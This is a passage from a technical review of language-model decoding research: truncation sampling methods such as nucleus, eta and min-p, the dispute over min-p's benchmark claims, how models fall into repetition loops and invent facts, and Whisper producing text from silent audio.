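where p* is the true distribution and q is close to uniform. If q has a weight of 5% and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, each token receives only about one millionth from q, yet sampling draws from q once every 20 steps. Truncation should therefore remove q and keep every word that p* allows.

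By this standard, nucleus sampling cuts too much from peaked distributions. GPT-2 Large gave "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after "Donald" at the start of a document, so nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 excluded every other continuation. Hewitt and his co-authors proposed eta sampling, which discards tokens with a probability below the smaller of ε and √ε × e^(−H), where H is the entropy. With ε = 0.0009, the cutoff is 0.0009 for a peaked distribution but only about 0.00003 at 7 nats, the entropy of about 1,100 equally likely tokens.

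People preferred eta sampling to nucleus sampling for the endings of long documents, by 53% to 40%. But when a prompt listed countries and their capitals, nucleus sampling allowed only the correct capital of Ghana, while eta sampling also allowed other continuations. A sampling rule that works well for long documents can therefore allow wrong answers to factual questions.

Eta sampling lowers its probability cutoff when the distribution is flat, on the assumption that the model has estimated the distribution well. After "The", for instance, the distribution is flat because the training data contain many examples of what can follow. Hewitt and colleagues call this assumption "probably the most tenuous" in their argument. In the common account of errors, by contrast, a flat distribution is a sign of missing knowledge.

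### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, introduced min-p as a way to keep text coherent at high temperatures. In their example, the model predicts the next word in a sentence attributing rainbows to the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. Raising the temperature to 3 cut the probability of "light" from 98.3% to 34.4%. Nucleus sampling raised it only to 38.2%, while min-p discarded every candidate except "light" and "sunlight" and raised it to 80.9%.

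They reported better accuracy as well as better writing. These are some of their results for Mistral 7B on GPQA, the set of difficult science questions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Temperature | GPQA, nucleus | GPQA, min-p | GSM8K, nucleus | GSM8K, min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.0% | 29.2% | 36.1% | 35.2% |
| 1.0 | 25.0% | 25.9% | 27.7% | 30.9% |
| 1.5 | 24.8% | 28.1% | 0.7% | 18.4% |
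| 2.0 | 6.5% | 26.3% | 0% | 6.2% |

Min-p's largest gains over nucleus sampling are at temperatures that reduce accuracy with both methods. GPQA questions have four options, so min-p's 26.3% at a temperature of 2 is about what guessing would achieve. On GSM8K, the best result in the table comes from nucleus sampling at the lowest temperature.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the evidence and rejected the claim that min-p is generally better. The original analysis of human ratings had left out a third of the scores, those for sampling without truncation. Schaeffer and his colleagues ran 12 tests on the ratings, and only one difference remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Nguyen and his co-authors then ran a second human study, but min-p did better only in conditions where quality and diversity were lower than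 in other settings.

Schaeffer and colleagues also ran GSM8K on nine models, in base and chat versions, at 31 temperatures. Once each method had the same number of settings to choose from, min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others. In a rerun with a different prompt format, min-p scored higher on 2 of 12 models. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the data are weak evidence of a benefit at high temperatures.

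### When discarding the tail improves accuracy

In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) found that the benefit of truncation depends on the model. He tested 13 open models on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Without truncation, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro when the temperature was raised from 0.7 to 1.3, while the other seven lost at most 10.

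In the six fragile models, the share of replies that ran to the length limit or never gave an answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points, while the share with a completed but wrong answer stayed flat or fell. Tail tokens had mostly kept the models from completing an answer, rather than leading them to a wrong one as the common account would suggest.

At a temperature of 1.3, every truncation method improved the accuracy of the fragile models La Rosa tested it on, and the best method brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at 0.7. For models that kept their accuracy, no method reliably beat plain sampling at 0.7 or 1.0, the range that covers most default settings. The largest gain was 3.3 points, but each test had only 50 questions, so the data can't rule out a true gain of up to 9 points.

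Post-training also affected fragility. Llama 3.1 8B lost 38 points on MMLU-Pro, while Hermes 3, which has the same base model but different post-training, lost 19.

Picking a different token often leads to the same answer. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, ran pairs of sampling methods so that their texts matched until a draw landed on a token that only one method allowed. With a small Qwen model on GSM8K, min-p and nucleus sampling had diverged in 73% of texts by 256 tokens and in 93.5% by 1,024. The 73% figure corresponds to a risk of only about 0.5% per token, compounded as in the earlier calculation.

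Accuracy differed by at most about 2.4 percentage points within each of the eight pairs of methods for which both divergence and accuracy were measured. In one example, the two texts diverged at the ninth token, but both reached the right answer. A lower-ranked token can therefore be another way to begin the same solution.

### Variety or ignorance

The proof by Tomov and colleagues implies that a cutoff based on the shape of a distribution can't distinguish cases where many continuations are good from cases where the model lacks the information to choose. *REAL Sampling* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two similar flat distributions. One covers possible names for a film's screenwriter, only a few of which are right. The other covers the first word of a new sentence, where many words would work. A strict cutoff removes wrong names but also makes the writing monotonous,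 while a loose one keeps the writing varied but lets wrong names through.

They look for the missing information in models of different sizes. In the Pythia family, whose members share the same training data, larger models have lower entropy on average. If the entropy at some position keeps falling as models grow, the smaller models were probably uncertain because they knew too little. If it levels off at a high value, the variety is probably real. Chang and his co-authors extend the curve to an imaginary model of infinite size and treat its entropy as real variety. They call the rest residual entropy, R, and set the nucleus threshold to

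p = e^(−R/T),

where T controls the balance between accuracy and variety. Suppose both distributions have an entropy of 2 nats, and the curve levels off at 0.5 for the screenwriter and 1.9 for the new sentence. With T = 2, the thresholds are 0.47 and 0.95, so the method cuts much more from the first distribution.

Running every model in the family at each step would be slow, so a network with 70 million parameters predicts the curve from the text. The network can't determine how many screenwriters each film had, but it can learn that names usually have few correct options and sentence openings have many. A version that didn't use the infinite-size estimate did worse, especially when the settings favoured accuracy over variety.

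Human judges compared the method with ordinary nucleus sampling on 100 prompts. They rated its text as more factual in 26% of comparisons and less factual in 20.5%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The gap widened to 35.5% against 21.5%, which was significant, when the method was combined with contrastive decoding, which favours tokens that are more probable under a large model than under a small one.

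The method assumes that a large enough model would approach the true distribution. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may fail because training data are limited. For a birthday that appears nowhere in the data, entropy would stay high however large the model, and the method could wrongly attribute that entropy to a variety of valid answers rather than to missing data.

### When the model runs out of answers

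Greedy decoding shows what a model produces when even its top candidate is weak. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) created this situation by asking models for more facts than exist. One of their 95 prompts began a numbered list of "25 colors" in the Olympic rings, which have only five colors. They labelled each item the models generated as correct, invented or repeated.

Models usually gave correct answers first, then invented ones, and finally repeated earlier items. Part of this order follows from the scoring, since an item counts as a repetition only after it has appeared once. In longer texts the change was gradual, with models rephrasing earlier statements before repeating them word for word.

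Small Pythia models mostly repeated themselves, while larger ones gave more correct answers and more invented ones. Longer pretraining had the same effect, and instruction tuning generally did too. When the prompts asked about people who do not exist, invented answers rose from about 15% of the total in models with fewer than a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones. The pattern also held when the prompt did not ask for 25 items. From the smaller to the larger Pythia models, average repetitions per list fell from 16.4 to 9.7 and invented answers rose from 2.9 to 6.2.

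Raising the temperature replaced some of the repetition with invented facts. It also reduced the number of correct answers, possibly because sampling sometimes skips a correct token that greedy decoding would pick. Nearly all the instruction-tuned models produced more invented facts when told to list only facts they were sure of.

Ivgi and colleagues created uncertainty through the task but did not measure it in the output. They point out that it may not appear there, because once a model falls back on repetition or invention, the next tokens may have high logits. Their results therefore support a link between missing knowledge and errors, but do not show that the distribution must be flat when an error occurs.

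### Low-entropy loops

In a repetition loop, the model's output probabilities are usually sharply peaked. Holtzman and colleagues found that the probability of a phrase rose each time it was repeated, even for most phrases chosen at random. Greedy text had a perplexity of 1.50, which corresponds to an average token probability of about 0.67, compared with 0.08 for human text. An error detector that looks for high entropy would therefore miss such a loop.

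Truncation can make a repetitive loop harder to escape. Hewitt and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large the openings of Wikipedia biographies with the last three tokens repeated five more times. The model kept repeating in 47% of its continuations with nucleus sampling and in 26% with eta sampling. Nucleus sampling probably did worse because it discards every alternative once the repeated token has enough probability, even though a lower-ranked token would improve the text in this case.

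Loops also have explanations other than missing knowledge. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) found that loops correlate strongly with repetition in the training data, and that selectively blocking attention to repeated words during training made loops much rarer. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which studies models that read text from images, describes loops as cases where one token or sequence dominates the distribution, and argues that the selection procedure is not their only cause.

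### Speech recognisers that transcribe silence

Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, shows how a deployed generative model behaves when its input has almost no signal. Its encoder processes the audio, and its decoder, a language model, predicts the transcript one token at a time. If nobody speaks, the correct transcript is empty.

In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for studying the language disorder aphasia. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) recounts that about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these hallucinations, 38% were harmful, for example because they described violence or made up associations between people. Hallucinations were more common for speakers with longer pauses, which are a symptom of aphasia.

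Zolkepli tested Whisper large-v3 on clips with no speech at all:

| Audio | Clips | Transcript contained words | Any output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room tone (near silence) | 42 | 61.9% | 100% |
| Music | 600 | 97.0% | 100% |
| Other sounds | 1,168 | 89.9% | 100% |

The last column counts even a lone full stop as an error, which can greatly change the reported rate. Other studies used different recordings. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a rate of 40.3% for the same model, measured by Barański and colleagues in 2025. Aparin, Popov and colleagues found 86.9% in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026). Three recognisers other than Whisper, tested in *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), also produced text for 25% to 29% of noise recordings.

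Zolkepli attributes the invented text to language patterns the decoder learned in training, which shape the output more when the audio provides little evidence. The invented phrases, such as "thank you for watching", come from a small set that varies by language. Kang and colleagues found similar defaults when finetuned language models answered unfamiliar questions. Zolkepli used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so random sampling did not cause the inventions. He did not measure the entropy of the output distributions, so they may have been flat or peaked.

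The encoder's internal state contains information about whether the decoder will invent speech. By shifting that state, Aparin and colleagues reduced the rate of invented speech for large-v3 from 86.9% to 27.3%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech.

Training can also teach the model to output nothing when there is no speech, but it may then miss real speech. One version of Whisper whose training included non-speech audio produced words on 16.7% of the near-silent clips, but it recovered only 41.1% of phrases that someone had spoken, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. Zolkepli therefore added synthetic recordings of the stock phrases, so that the model would learn when to transcribe them and when to output nothing. The best resulting model produced words on 2.4% of the near-silent clips and recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases, but still produced words on 47.8% of real recordings without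 a voice.
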